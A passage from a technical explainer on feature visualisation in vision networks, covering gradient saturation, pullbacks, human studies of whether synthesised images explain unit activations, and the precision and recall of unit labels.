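Linse and colleagues' remedy, ProxyGrad, computes the gradient with a leaky slope but doesn't change how the network processes the image. They tried it on the class scores of ResNet18, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Without any regularisation, ProxyGrad raised the average score from about 40 to about 50 after 10 steps, and from about 300 to about 330 after 500 steps. With slight blurring and rotation, it raised the average from about 100 to about 130 after 500 steps. When they put leaky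 ReLUs into the network itself, the resulting images tended to activate the original network less than images from ordinary gradient ascent did.

A larger leak moves ProxyGrad closer to weight projection, just as more softening did for the sigmoids in the previous section. With a leak slope of 0.3, the picture for the class "poncho" filled with animal faces. Linse and colleagues speculate that a part of the network that mainly processes faces had come to dominate. Someone who saw only that picture might conclude that the network associates ponchos with animals.

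### Class scores and probabilities

The softmax at the end of a classifier is nearly flat for a class when its probability is close to 0 or 1. The slope of a class's probability p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), as for a sigmoid. If 1,000 classes have equal scores, each has a probability of 0.001 and a slope of about 0.001, so a search that maximises one class's probability starts where the slope is close to zero.

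In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score before the softmax, but for a different reason. A search can raise a class's probability by lowering the other classes' scores. For example, if "ostrich" and "crane" both have a score of 5 and the other classes are negligible, each has a probability of 0.5. Raising the ostrich score to 8 gives ostrich a probability of 0.95, and so does lowering the crane score to 2. The search may therefore remove signs of a crane instead of adding signs of an ostrich. The researchers also tried maximising the probability, but the pictures were less clear.

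*Feature Visualization* offers the rival explanation that softmax is harder to optimise. One way to test this is to maximise the logarithm of the probability, which has its maximum at the same image. With 1,000 classes scored equally, the slope with respect to the class's own score is then 0.999 instead of 0.001. Olah and colleagues report that, in their experience, this didn't seem to work any better than using the raw probabilities, but they give no measured comparison. Their experience suggests that the plateau isn't the main problem, since the logarithm removes it but still rewards lowering the other scores.

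Weight projection starts from the weights that produce the class score, so the softmax doesn't affect it.

### Gates on whole channels

Some convolutional networks, such as the EfficientNet family, still contain sigmoids in squeeze-and-excitation blocks. Such a block averages each channel over the whole image, passes the averages through two small layers and a sigmoid to get a gain between 0 and 1 for each channel, and multiplies each channel by its gain.

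Saturation matters here only when the gate is nearly closed. At a pre-activation of 5, the gate is nearly flat, but it lets through 99.3% of the channel, so the gradient still reaches the pixels through the channel. At −5, only 0.7% gets through and the gate's slope is only 0.0066, so gradient ascent may never reopen the gate and reveal what the channel could contribute. MobileNetV3 uses ReLU6(z + 3)/6 as its gate, which is exactly flat below −3 and above 3.

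Because the gains depend on averages over the whole image, a channel can be open for a photograph of a beach and closed for random noise. Starting the search from a photograph can therefore help. Weight projection leaves out the gates, so it draws every channel as if it were fully open.

### GELU and SiLU

Many vision transformers use GELU, and EfficientNets use SiLU. Both functions look like smoothed ReLUs and multiply the pre-activation z by a gate between 0 and 1. SiLU's gate is the sigmoid of z, and GELU's is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. By the 0.001 threshold from the first section, GELU is saturated for pre-activations below about −3.8 and SiLU below about −9.

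They cause another problem well before that point, because neither function always rises with z. SiLU falls to a minimum of −0.28 at z = −1.28, then climbs back towards 0 as z becomes more negative. GELU has a similar dip at z = −0.75. If a SiLU unit starts with a pre-activation of −3, its activation is −0.14 and the slope is −0.088, so gradient ascent on the activation makes the pre-activation more negative. The activation rises towards 0 while the search moves away from images that activate the unit strongly.

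As with ReLU, maximising the pre-activation prevents this for the unit itself, but the gradient can still have the wrong sign for units in the layers below.

### Attention and normalisation

In a transformer's attention layers, a softmax sets how much each patch takes from every other patch. If a patch's scores for two patches are 8 and 0, the weights are 0.9997 and 0.0003, and the slope of each weight with respect to its score is also about 0.0003. If the second patch contains something that would excite the unit, gradient ascent gets hardly any signal from it, either through its content or through the scores that could redirect attention to it.

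Weight projection has a more basic difficulty here because the attention weights don't exist until the network has processed an image, so no fixed product of weights connects one patch to another. One has to choose the attention weights, for instance by using those the network computes for a particular photograph.

The output of a normalisation layer also flattens as one of its inputs grows. RMSNorm, a common type, divides a patch's numbers by their root mean square. Suppose a patch has 768 numbers and all but one of them have a typical size of 1. As the remaining number grows from 1 to 100, its normalised value rises only from 1 to 26.7, and the slope falls from about 1 to 0.019. The normalised value cannot exceed 27.7, the square root of 768. A search that tries to excite a unit through one very large number will therefore gain less and less as that number grows.

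### Tanh in place of normalisation

In 2025, researchers proposed putting an S-shaped function where the normalisation layers had been. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) introduced Dynamic Tanh, which computes

DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

separately for each number x, where γ, α and β are learned. The network's activation functions, such as GELU or ReLU, stay as they were.

Dynamic Tanh is almost linear for small inputs, so only unusually large inputs saturate it. If α is 0.5, for example, an input of 10 gives tanh(5), where the slope is about 5,500 times smaller than at 0. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026), which proposes an alternative for language models, warns that saturation may make Dynamic Tanh more prone to vanishing gradients than normalisation is. The warning is about training, but activation maximisation also sends gradients through these layers.

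*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm, along with a variant called DyISRU that handles outliers more like normalisation does. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) replaces tanh with the error function, erf, whose slope falls off faster. At 3, the slope is 0.00014 for erf and 0.0099 for tanh. The resulting layer, Derf, outperformed both LayerNorm and Dynamic Tanh in the paper's tests. A network can therefore be more accurate with a function that saturates sooner, although the learned scale α determines how many values reach the flat part.

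For weight projection, these layers are simpler than normalisation because they apply the same function to every image. One can approximate that function by its slope at 0, which works for small inputs but overstates the effect of large ones.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is designed so that most of its features are exactly zero for any image. Many versions apply a ReLU to each feature, so a search for an inactive feature's preferred input starts with a zero gradient, as it does for an inactive ReLU unit in the vision model. In both cases, the remedy is to maximise the weighted sum before the ReLU.

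Other versions keep only the k largest features and set the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and three features have values of 4, 3 and 2.9. The third has an output and gradient of 0, but if its value rose to 3.1, its output would jump from 0 to 3.1. One can still maximise a feature's value before the selection, but other features may be even stronger in the resulting image, leaving the chosen one off. It therefore makes sense to check that the feature is active for the finished image. Weight projection does not account for the selection either.

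### Pullbacks

Satkiewicz and colleagues' pullbacks, which the previous section described briefly, are an attempt to deal with many of these components in one way. At any particular image x, one can write each layer as a matrix multiplied by the layer's input. The matrix depends on the image, because it contains the gains that the network applies there. Multiplying the matrices together gives a single matrix W(x) for the whole network, and, leaving biases aside, the network's output is W(x)x. If the vector u picks out one class, the pullback is

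ν = W(x)′u,

where the prime means that rows and columns change places. The class score is then ν·x, just as a linear unit's pre-activation is w·x.

A unit that computes g(z)z, where g is the gate, has slope g(z) + z g′(z), and the pullback keeps only g(z). The second term is zero for a ReLU, but not for SiLU or GELU. Satkiewicz and colleagues hold the mean and variance constant in LayerNorm. They also hold the attention weights constant, so the signal goes back through attention only via the values.

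They don't discuss tanh, but the definition can be extended to it for illustration. Since tanh(z) equals z multiplied by tanh(z)/z, tanh(z)/z can serve as the gate. At a pre-activation of 5, the pullback's gain is 0.2, while the slope of tanh is 0.00018.

| Function | Pullback gain at −3 | Slope at −3 | Pullback gain at 5 | Slope at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SiLU | 0.047 | −0.088 | 0.993 | 1.027 |
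| GELU | 0.0013 | −0.012 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tanh | 0.33 | 0.0099 | 0.20 | 0.00018 |

The SiLU unit that started at −3 shows why the sign of the gain matters. The pullback's gain is positive, so following it raises the pre-activation. As the pre-activation rises, the activation first drops from −0.14 to −0.28, then increases without limit. A step along the pullback would always increase the score if the gains stayed fixed, but they change, so a step can lower it. Here, that allows the search to cross the dip.

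A sigmoid is harder to treat this way because it outputs 0.5 when its pre-activation z is 0, and the pullback of a function that doesn't pass through zero depends on how we write the function. If we treat the 0.5 as a separate constant and write only the rest as a gain multiplied by z, the pullback at (2, 2, 1) in the previous section's three-pixel example is (0.25, 0.38, 5.0), which points almost entirely at the closed x₃ path. Repeated steps lead to about (0.85, 0.70, 2.79), where h is 7.34, compared with 2.90 for gradient ascent and 7.81 at the true maximum. If we don't separate out the 0.5, the x₃ unit's gain is −0.0000045 and the path stays closed.

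### Softened gates

Satkiewicz and colleagues soften a ReLU by replacing its hard gate with Φ(z/τ) when they compute the pullback. Φ is GELU's gate function, and the temperature τ controls how soft the gate is. They also soften max pooling, so that values just below the largest still receive part of the signal.

Hard gates can make a gradient change abruptly between similar images. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁). At (0.1, 1.9), both ReLUs are active and the gradient is (0, 1). At (−0.1, 2.1), the second ReLU is inactive and the gradient is (1, 1), 45° from the first. With τ = 0.6, the softened pullbacks at these points are (0.43, 1.0) and (0.57, 1.0), which are almost the same.

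Softening the gate affects only units close to their threshold. With τ = 0.6, a unit with a pre-activation of −0.5 gets a gain of 0.20, but one at −3 gets 0.0000003. For the curve detector with an average pre-activation of −200, the gate would stay shut unless τ were much larger, which would bring the result closer to a weight projection.

### What the tests found

Pullbacks improved on gradients in 46 of the 60 comparisons in the previous section, which used ResNet50, VGG11 and a Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT). In the two convolutional networks, pullbacks did better in 33 of 40 comparisons, and the whole difference came from softening. In the transformer, pullbacks did better in 13 of 20. The researchers left its gates and attention weights unchanged, so the difference there came from not differentiating them.

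The gain was much larger in the convolutional networks. A single backward pass with softened pullbacks reduced the average infidelity by a factor of 14 for ResNet50 and 6 for VGG11, but only 1.4 for PVT. In the five-step search, the factors were 5.5 for ResNet50, 3.3 for VGG11 and 2.8 for PVT.

Satkiewicz and colleagues also varied the temperature. The table shows the single-pass results. Lower infidelity is better, as is higher faithfulness correlation, which measures whether the image regions that an explanation marks as important are the ones that change the score when covered.

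| ReLU gate | Infidelity, ResNet50 | Infidelity, VGG11 | Faithfulness correlation, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (gradient) | 83.3 | 100.1 | 0.24 |
| τ = 0.3 | 25.5 | 38.2 | 0.38 |
| τ = 0.4 | 7.8 | 25.6 | 0.42 |
| τ = 0.5 | 6.1 | 19.0 | 0.41 |
| τ = 0.6 | 6.0 | 16.3 | 0.39 |
| τ = 1 | 6.6 | 14.6 | 0.33 |

For ResNet50, both measures were best at an intermediate temperature. This fits the idea that a gradient leaves out too many paths and a weight projection includes too many. The evidence is indirect, though, because the table stops at τ = 1, far short of a full weight projection, and VGG11's infidelity was still falling there.

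The choice of measure probably favours softening. To calculate infidelity, the researchers replaced square patches of a photograph with random values. This is a large change, whereas a gradient describes only very small ones, so a method designed to average over similar images has an advantage. A measure called Focus is less open to this objection. It uses mosaics of several photographs and measures how much of an explanation falls on those that show the right class. Pullbacks improved Focus scores in all 12 comparisons, for example from 0.63 to 0.75 in a single pass on ResNet50. Five of the seven comparisons in which pullbacks did worse involved monotonicity correlation, which tests whether altering pixels with a higher attribution changes the score more.

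The people who devised the method produced all these results. The measures also test explanations of a class score for a given photograph, not whether a picture shows a hidden unit's preferred input. Linse's experiment gives some independent support for softening ReLU gates, and its measure is more relevant to that question because it recorded how strongly the finished pictures activated the original network. But it also covered only class outputs, and the same kind of softening produced the animal faces on the poncho.

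## Do the pictures explain responses to natural images?

Even if a search finds a unit's true preferred input, the result is a single image, usually unlike any photograph, and people want to use it to understand how the unit responds to photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared synthesised images with photographs in InceptionV1. The synthesised images nearly always activated a channel about ten times as strongly as its top-activating photographs did. When the researchers stopped each search at the activation level of photographs, the images had little contrast and showed hardly anything recognisable. The readable images therefore came from activations higher than photographs reach.

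### Do the same units respond?

Geirhos and colleagues devised a check for this problem. If a picture of the "cat" output explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do. They used the output units of InceptionV1 because we already know which class each one is meant to detect. They picked ten classes at random, made ten pictures of each with the 2017 method, and left out photographs that the network misclassified.

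For each layer, they compared the activations for two images by their Spearman rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. If four units have activations of 9, 4, 1 and 0 for a photograph and 90, 40, 10 and 0 for a synthesised image, the correlation is 1, because the order is the same. The correlation therefore doesn't fall just because synthesised images activate units much more strongly.

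They then placed each result on a scale where 0 is the average similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. Suppose two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.30 in some layer, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph have 0.20, and a cat photograph and the "cat" picture have 0.22. The picture's score is then (0.22 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.2.

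The scores stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, a "cat" picture was about as different from a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an aeroplane would be. They rose in the last third, which is unsurprising because the search had maximised the output that these layers feed. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Differences in the earliest layers may not matter much, because a picture can have odd colours and still show the right object. The low scores in the middle layers are more troubling, because Olah and colleagues describe units there that respond to parts of objects.

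Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the pictures scored low simply because they were unlike the training images. They recalculated both ends of the scale with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard models are roughly 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only classes that ImageNet lacks. In both sets, photographs of the same class still resembled one another much more than the pictures resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the low scores, although the pictures may be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

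The check may be too strict because it compares whole layers, position by position, including units that have nothing to do with the class. Many photographs of cats, for example, also show sofas and floors. A picture that showed only cat features, scattered over the whole image, would score as less similar for leaving out the sofas and floors, even if the cat features were correct. The check also covered only class outputs, in one network and with one visualisation method, so we can't infer from it how pictures of hidden units would score.

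It is too lenient in another respect. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which all cows stand on grass. If a unit detects grass but its picture shows a realistic cow on grass, the picture will pass, and a reader may think the unit detects cows. Görgün and colleagues' method, which searches for images whose earlier activations resemble those of reference photographs, would probably score well for the same reason, so a high score wouldn't show that it had found what the unit responds to.

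### Two functions with the same picture

A better method might pass this check, but Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any image that maximises a unit's response can guarantee. The weighted sum of pixels in the first section is a special case.

Suppose every pixel value and the unit's activation lie between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation gives a person the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with those two activations. The person then tries to predict the activation for some other image. If they guess the midpoint of the two activations, their error is at most half the difference between them. The theorem shows that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error.

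One pixel with brightness x is enough to see why:

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and f₂(x) = min(1, 2x).

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualisations can be identical. At x = 0.5, however, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. A person who has only the visualisation must make the same prediction for both, so the prediction will be wrong by at least half the range for at least one of them. The person also can't tell whether the activation is nearer to the maximum or the minimum.

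Both functions are easy to build from one ReLU unit. f₁ is a unit with a weight of 2 and a bias of −1, and f₂ is 1 minus the output of a unit with a weight of −2 and a bias of 1. The example doesn't depend on the flat stretches, where many values of x share the minimum or maximum. The functions x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ each have a single minimum at 0 and a single maximum at 1, but at x = 0.5 they are about 0.001 and 0.999.

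Extra knowledge about the function helps only if it is very restrictive. The table shows what one can reliably predict from a perfect visualisation under different assumptions.

| What one knows about the function | Exact value | Approximate value | Nearer to maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimise its average error | No | No | No |
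| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

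The pair f₁ and f₂ accounts for several rows at once, because both functions consist of linear pieces, never decrease, and can be the output of a small network. Someone could also train a network to compute either one by choosing suitable data. Convexity helps a little. It rules out f₂, because a convex function can't rise above the straight line between two of its points, but an error of at least a quarter of the range is still unavoidable.

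A limit on the slope helps more if it is tight. The slopes of f₁ and f₂ never exceed 2, so a limit of 2 allows both. If one knew that the slope never exceeded 1, the only function that could rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 would be x itself, and the visualisation would determine the function completely. Adversarial examples show that ordinary image networks are far from having such a tight limit.

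The argument also applies to top-activating images. Two functions can give their highest values to the same ten photographs and very different values to the rest, even to images quite close to those ten.

### Is the worst case realistic?

The proof shows that misleading cases exist, but not how often they occur in trained networks. It also considers only the largest error over all images in the pixel range, and the image that produces it might be noise that nobody would show the network. One could build a neural network with the disagreement at any chosen photograph, but training may seldom produce such a network.

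In response to this objection, Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce, and that each belongs to a large family of similar ones. They concede that the frequency of such functions may depend on the training data. Calculating that frequency would require knowing which functions training tends to produce, which is still an open question in learning theory.

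They also had to reconcile the theorem with experiments in which people used pictures to predict activations more accurately than by guessing. They see no contradiction. For any function that a person reads correctly, there is another with the same picture that the person would read wrongly, and the person can't tell from the picture which one the unit computes. This is right, but it doesn't establish how often people go wrong in practice, which can only be found by testing them. Trained units are not an even sample of all possible functions, so a person's usual way of reading pictures could be right much more often than wrong.

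### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues showed people two photographs and asked which one activated a channel of InceptionV1 more. One was among the 110 photographs, out of 50,000 from ImageNet, that activated the channel most, and the other was among the 20 that activated it least. The participants also saw nine reference images with very high activations on one side of the screen and nine with very low activations on the other. These were either synthesised images or other photographs.

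Ten people with experience of such networks took part, and the test covered 45 channels in nine layers. They chose correctly in 82% of cases with synthesised images and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing.

A second experiment had 23 participants, 10 experts and 13 people without a background in the field, and the experts did no better than the others. With nine high and nine low reference images, participants scored 72% with synthesised images and 91% with photographs. With a single high image, they scored 64% and 73%. The results also don't seem to depend on the choice of channels. Participants scored only slightly better on channels the researchers had picked for their clear pictures than on random ones, and the difference was not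 significant.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage because the participants had to judge other photographs. A participant might match one beach to another without knowing whether the channel detects sand, sea or sky. Borowski and colleagues answer that the pictures are meant to explain how units respond to natural images. This is a good reason to prefer photographs for predicting activations, but it doesn't show that people who saw them understood what caused the activation.

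### Covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues had recommended synthesised images because they separate causes from coincidences. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took photographs that strongly activate a unit, made two copies of each, and covered part of each copy with a 90×90-pixel square. In one copy, they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced the activation least. People then had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For example, someone who knows that a unit detects dogs' eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

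Participants were recruited online in groups of 50. One group saw no reference images, and each of the others saw a different kind, such as photographs blurred except for the most important patch. The two lead researchers also took all five versions of the test.

| Reference images | Online participants | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both | 67% | 68% |
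| Blurred photographs | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

All the pictures helped, but only by 6 or 7 percentage points for the online participants, and synthesised images had no advantage over photographs. Even without pictures, a participant would have been right 63% of the time by always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, or by always choosing the one in which the square hid the more uniform area.

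People who saw synthesised images also agreed less with one another. Their agreement score was 0.14, compared with 0.33 for people who saw photographs and 0.28 for those who saw no references, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People may have interpreted the same synthesised images differently.

The task was hard partly because the square covers about a sixth of a 224×224-pixel photograph and can hide several features at once. People also tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation, especially for units in one of the two types of layer branch tested. Removing features more precisely might reveal an advantage that this test missed, but so far there is no evidence that synthesised images help people identify causes better than photographs do.

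### Less extreme photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the two-photograph test on nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They collected more than 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

People chose correctly about 80% of the time when the references were photographs, with little difference between networks. Synthesised images helped less in every network where the researchers compared the two. The researchers did not use Ghiasi and colleagues' method for vision transformers because they found one of its steps hard to justify. Newer networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and with synthesised images, people's scores even seemed to fall as the networks' ImageNet accuracy rose.

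Synthesised images worked significantly better for a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, though photographs were still far more helpful. The improvement fits the account of noise in the second section, since such a network is less sensitive to fine patterns that people can't see. Geirhos and colleagues also noticed that synthesised images and photographs activate units more similarly in such a network.

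In all these tests, one photograph activated the unit about as strongly as any in the dataset and the other about as weakly. Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by choosing less extreme photographs. In the mildest version, the strongly activating photograph still activated the unit more than about 99% of the dataset did. People's scores fell sharply when their references were photographs, and fell to close to 50% when their references were synthesised images. Some units that were easy to understand in the original test were not easy in the harder ones.

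This is strong evidence that pictures of a unit's maximum explain little about its ordinary behaviour, because most of a unit's activations are lower still. But the harder photographs may activate the unit for a different reason than the most extreme ones. The researchers consider this unlikely because the distribution of each unit's activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly. However, different kinds of photographs can produce overlapping activations that don't form separate peaks. For example, a unit might respond strongly to tennis balls and moderately to lemons. People would then fail on the lemons because the unit is polysemantic, which a picture of its maximum would not show.

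### The right answer by elimination

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, questions the two-photograph test. The participants also saw images with very low activations, so they could answer correctly by recognising what the unit does not respond to. If all the low-activation images show corn and one of the two photographs does too, the other photograph is probably correct, whatever the unit detects.

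To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the high reference images with photographs from the middle of the ranking, at position 25,000 out of 50,000. These show almost nothing about what the unit detects, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, over 2,480 trials, and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, over 1,840 trials. Both are significantly above 50%.

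The effect matters for comparisons between networks. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues calculate that ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its own, which reverses the order. Subtraction may not be the right correction, though, because a network with a higher baseline has less room to improve on it. If people understood some units and chose correctly at the baseline rate for the rest, the share they understood would be (83 − 60)/(100 − 60), or 57.5%, for ResNet-50 and (80 − 53.6)/(100 − 53.6), or 56.9%, for ViT-B/32, which would make the two networks practically equal.

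Elimination could also have favoured photographs over synthesised images, because it is easier to compare a photograph with other photographs, but it can't account for their whole advantage. In one version of the test by Borowski and colleagues, participants saw a single high image and no low ones, and they still scored 73% with photographs and 64% with synthesised images. The test with covered squares didn't use low images either, and participants did equally well with both kinds of image. The evidence therefore still suggests that synthesised images are no better than photographs, but the size of the photographs' advantage is uncertain.

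### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between photographs with two tasks that people could not solve by elimination. In one, people clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders rather than single units, to avoid polysemanticity. For each feature, people first saw a MACO picture and nine top-activating photographs with heat maps of where the feature was active.

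A click's score depends on how the heat at that point ranks within the new photograph. The researchers rescale the ranks so that a point of average heat scores 50 and the hottest point scores 100. For example, if the average heat is higher than the heat at 70% of the pixels, a click on a point hotter than 85% of them scores 75. The rescaling is necessary because some features are active in a small spot and others over most of the image.

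The study covered six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two of the networks learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images for general use. The table shows the median click scores, the median similarity scores between different people's descriptions of the same feature, and people's average confidence in their descriptions.

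| Network | Clicks (50 is chance) | Similarity of descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labelled photographs | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

In all six networks, people could predict where features are active in new photographs, so the material they saw was informative. It isn't clear how much the synthesised pictures contributed, because everyone saw them together with the photographs and heat maps. People were most confident about DINOv2, although its features had the lowest scores for both clicks and similarity of descriptions, so confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has understood a feature.

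The scores were not significantly related to how well the networks classified or segmented images. They were higher for networks whose features are active in small regions. The rank correlation between this property and the click scores was 0.91, but with only six networks, some other difference between them could explain it. Both measures also use the heat maps. The similarity of the descriptions doesn't depend on heat maps, and its correlation with the same property was 0.82.

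### Straighter paths

The theorem suggests that simpler functions should be easier to understand from a picture. Geirhos and colleagues looked for this effect in 84 InceptionV1 units that already had scores from the two-photograph test. For each unit, they ran 512 steps of gradient ascent from each of its 20 top-activating photographs and measured the angle between each gradient and the next.

For a plain weighted sum, this angle is always 0. In a deeper unit, the gradient changes direction as the gains of the lower units change, so a small angle indicates that the unit behaves almost like a weighted sum along that stretch of the path.

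At the start of the path, units with smaller angles were easier for people to understand (rank correlation between angle and score −0.36, p = 0.001), but this correlation weakened as the researchers included later steps. A global measure, the path's average distance from a straight line between the photograph and the finished picture, did not correlate with people's scores (r = 0.02, p = 0.86).

The researchers call this evidence preliminary. A correlation of −0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ranks, and they examined several path lengths and two measures before singling out the early angles. The scores also come from the test that people can partly solve by elimination, which may be easier for some units than for others. But it is plausible that only the first steps would matter, because they are closest to real photographs, whereas the later steps show how the unit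 behaves on images it would never receive in ordinary use.

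## How does a unit get the wrong label?

People who rely on a unit's label rarely see the images behind it. The label "dog" looks the same whether it came from a thorough search or a poor one, so an error at any step is hard to notice from the label alone.

### From images to words

The image itself may be wrong, in which case even an accurate description of it is the wrong label for the unit. In the three-pixel example of saturation, the image was wrong because gradient ascent missed the x₃ path.

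An image may also be correct but show only one of several things that a unit responds to. Somebody who saw only the cat picture for the GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars would label the unit "cat".

Then someone has to name what the images show. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested this step on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They used a generator to make 100 images for each unit and asked at least five people what object, animal or place, if any, the images had in common.

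In the two hidden layers tested, fewer than 5% of units had pictures in which at least 80% of people saw a common object (about 11 of 256 units in one layer and 63 of 2,048 in the other). People mostly agreed on what these pictures showed, but their word matched the class of the photograph that activated the unit most for only 34% of these units in one layer and 23% in the other. For output units, it matched in 95% of cases.

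Agreement between people is therefore weak evidence that a label is right. A mismatch doesn't prove them wrong, though, because a unit that detects round green things could respond most to a photograph of almost any class. The question also favoured whole objects, since participants had to answer "no" if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture. Labels in general also tend to name whole objects. For example, "bicycle" comes to mind first for a unit that detects spokes.

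### Precision and recall

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images, of which 5,000 show dogs. A unit fires, meaning its activation exceeds a chosen threshold, on 60% of the dog images and 10% of the others.

| | Unit fires | Unit doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| No dog | 4,500 | 40,500 | 45,000 |
| Total | 7,500 | 42,500 | 50,000 |

The precision of the label "dog" is the share of the unit's firings that are due to dogs, which is 3,000/7,500, or 40%. Its recall is the share of dogs on which the unit fires, which is 60%. So the label is wrong for most of the images that activate the unit, and it also wrongly implies that the unit fires on the other 2,000 dogs.

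The top 100 images may still all show dogs, because they are only 1.3% of the 7,500 images on which the unit fires. The theorem of Geirhos and colleagues implies that these 100 images cannot rule out that the unit also fires on 4,500 images without dogs. A random sample of 100 from all 7,500 would expose the problem, because only about 40 would show dogs.

Precision also depends on how common dogs are in the dataset. If only 500 of the 50,000 images showed dogs and the unit fired at the same rates, 300 of its 5,250 firings would be due to dogs. Precision would drop to 6%, while recall would stay at 60%.

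### A butterfly detector that misses most butterflies

Something similar happens in real networks. In 2015, Bolei Zhou and colleagues called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same kind of object. Gale and colleagues applied roughly this criterion to AlexNet, using the 721,536 training photographs that the network classified correctly. One unit passed easily, because 59 of its top 60 photographs showed Monarch butterflies.

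However, these 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch photographs. Activations for the rest were spread over the unit's whole range, and 72 were exactly 0. With the threshold set at the top 60 images, the label "Monarch" has a precision of 98% and a recall of 5%.

A lower threshold catches more Monarchs but also more of the other photographs. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the largest gap between the share of Monarchs above it and the share of other photographs above it. The gap was 0.82, which is large, but they report that over 99% of the photographs above this threshold were not Monarchs. This figure sounds worse than it is because only about one photograph in 580 shows a Monarch. If a unit fired on every Monarch and on 10% of the other photographs, 98% of the photographs it fired on would still not be Monarchs.

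The unit clearly responds to something that is more common in Monarchs than elsewhere, perhaps a pattern of orange and black, but "Monarch detector" is a poor name for it. No unit examined came close to separating one class from all the others. The best one responded more strongly to 8% of Monarch photographs than to any photograph of another class.

### Several meanings in one unit

Any single label for a polysemantic unit is incomplete. If a unit fires on 1,000 cats, 1,000 foxes and 1,000 cars and on nothing else, the label "fox" has a precision of 33%. Its recall may still be 100%, in which case someone who tests the label only on foxes will find nothing wrong.

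This problem may be more common in larger models. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for units that recur in separately trained models. They ran the same inputs through two models and kept a pair of units, one from each model, if each was the unit whose activations correlated most with the other's. The vision models ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters.

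The number of recurring units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many recurring ones, so their share falls to 40% of what it was. In larger models, the recurring units became more selective, while the others, whose share grew, stayed less selective. A few selective units from a large model are therefore a poor guide to the rest. However, a unit without a partner in another model isn't necessarily polysemantic, since it may detect one thing that only its own model has learned.

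### What has to be absent

Labels usually name what excites a unit and leave out what inhibits it. Suppose a ReLU unit's pre-activation starts at 0, rises by 3 if an image contains fur, and falls by 4 if it contains water. A dog on a lawn gives 3, while a swimming dog gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The unit's top images all show fur, so the natural label is "fur", but the unit doesn't activate for any image that contains both fur and water.

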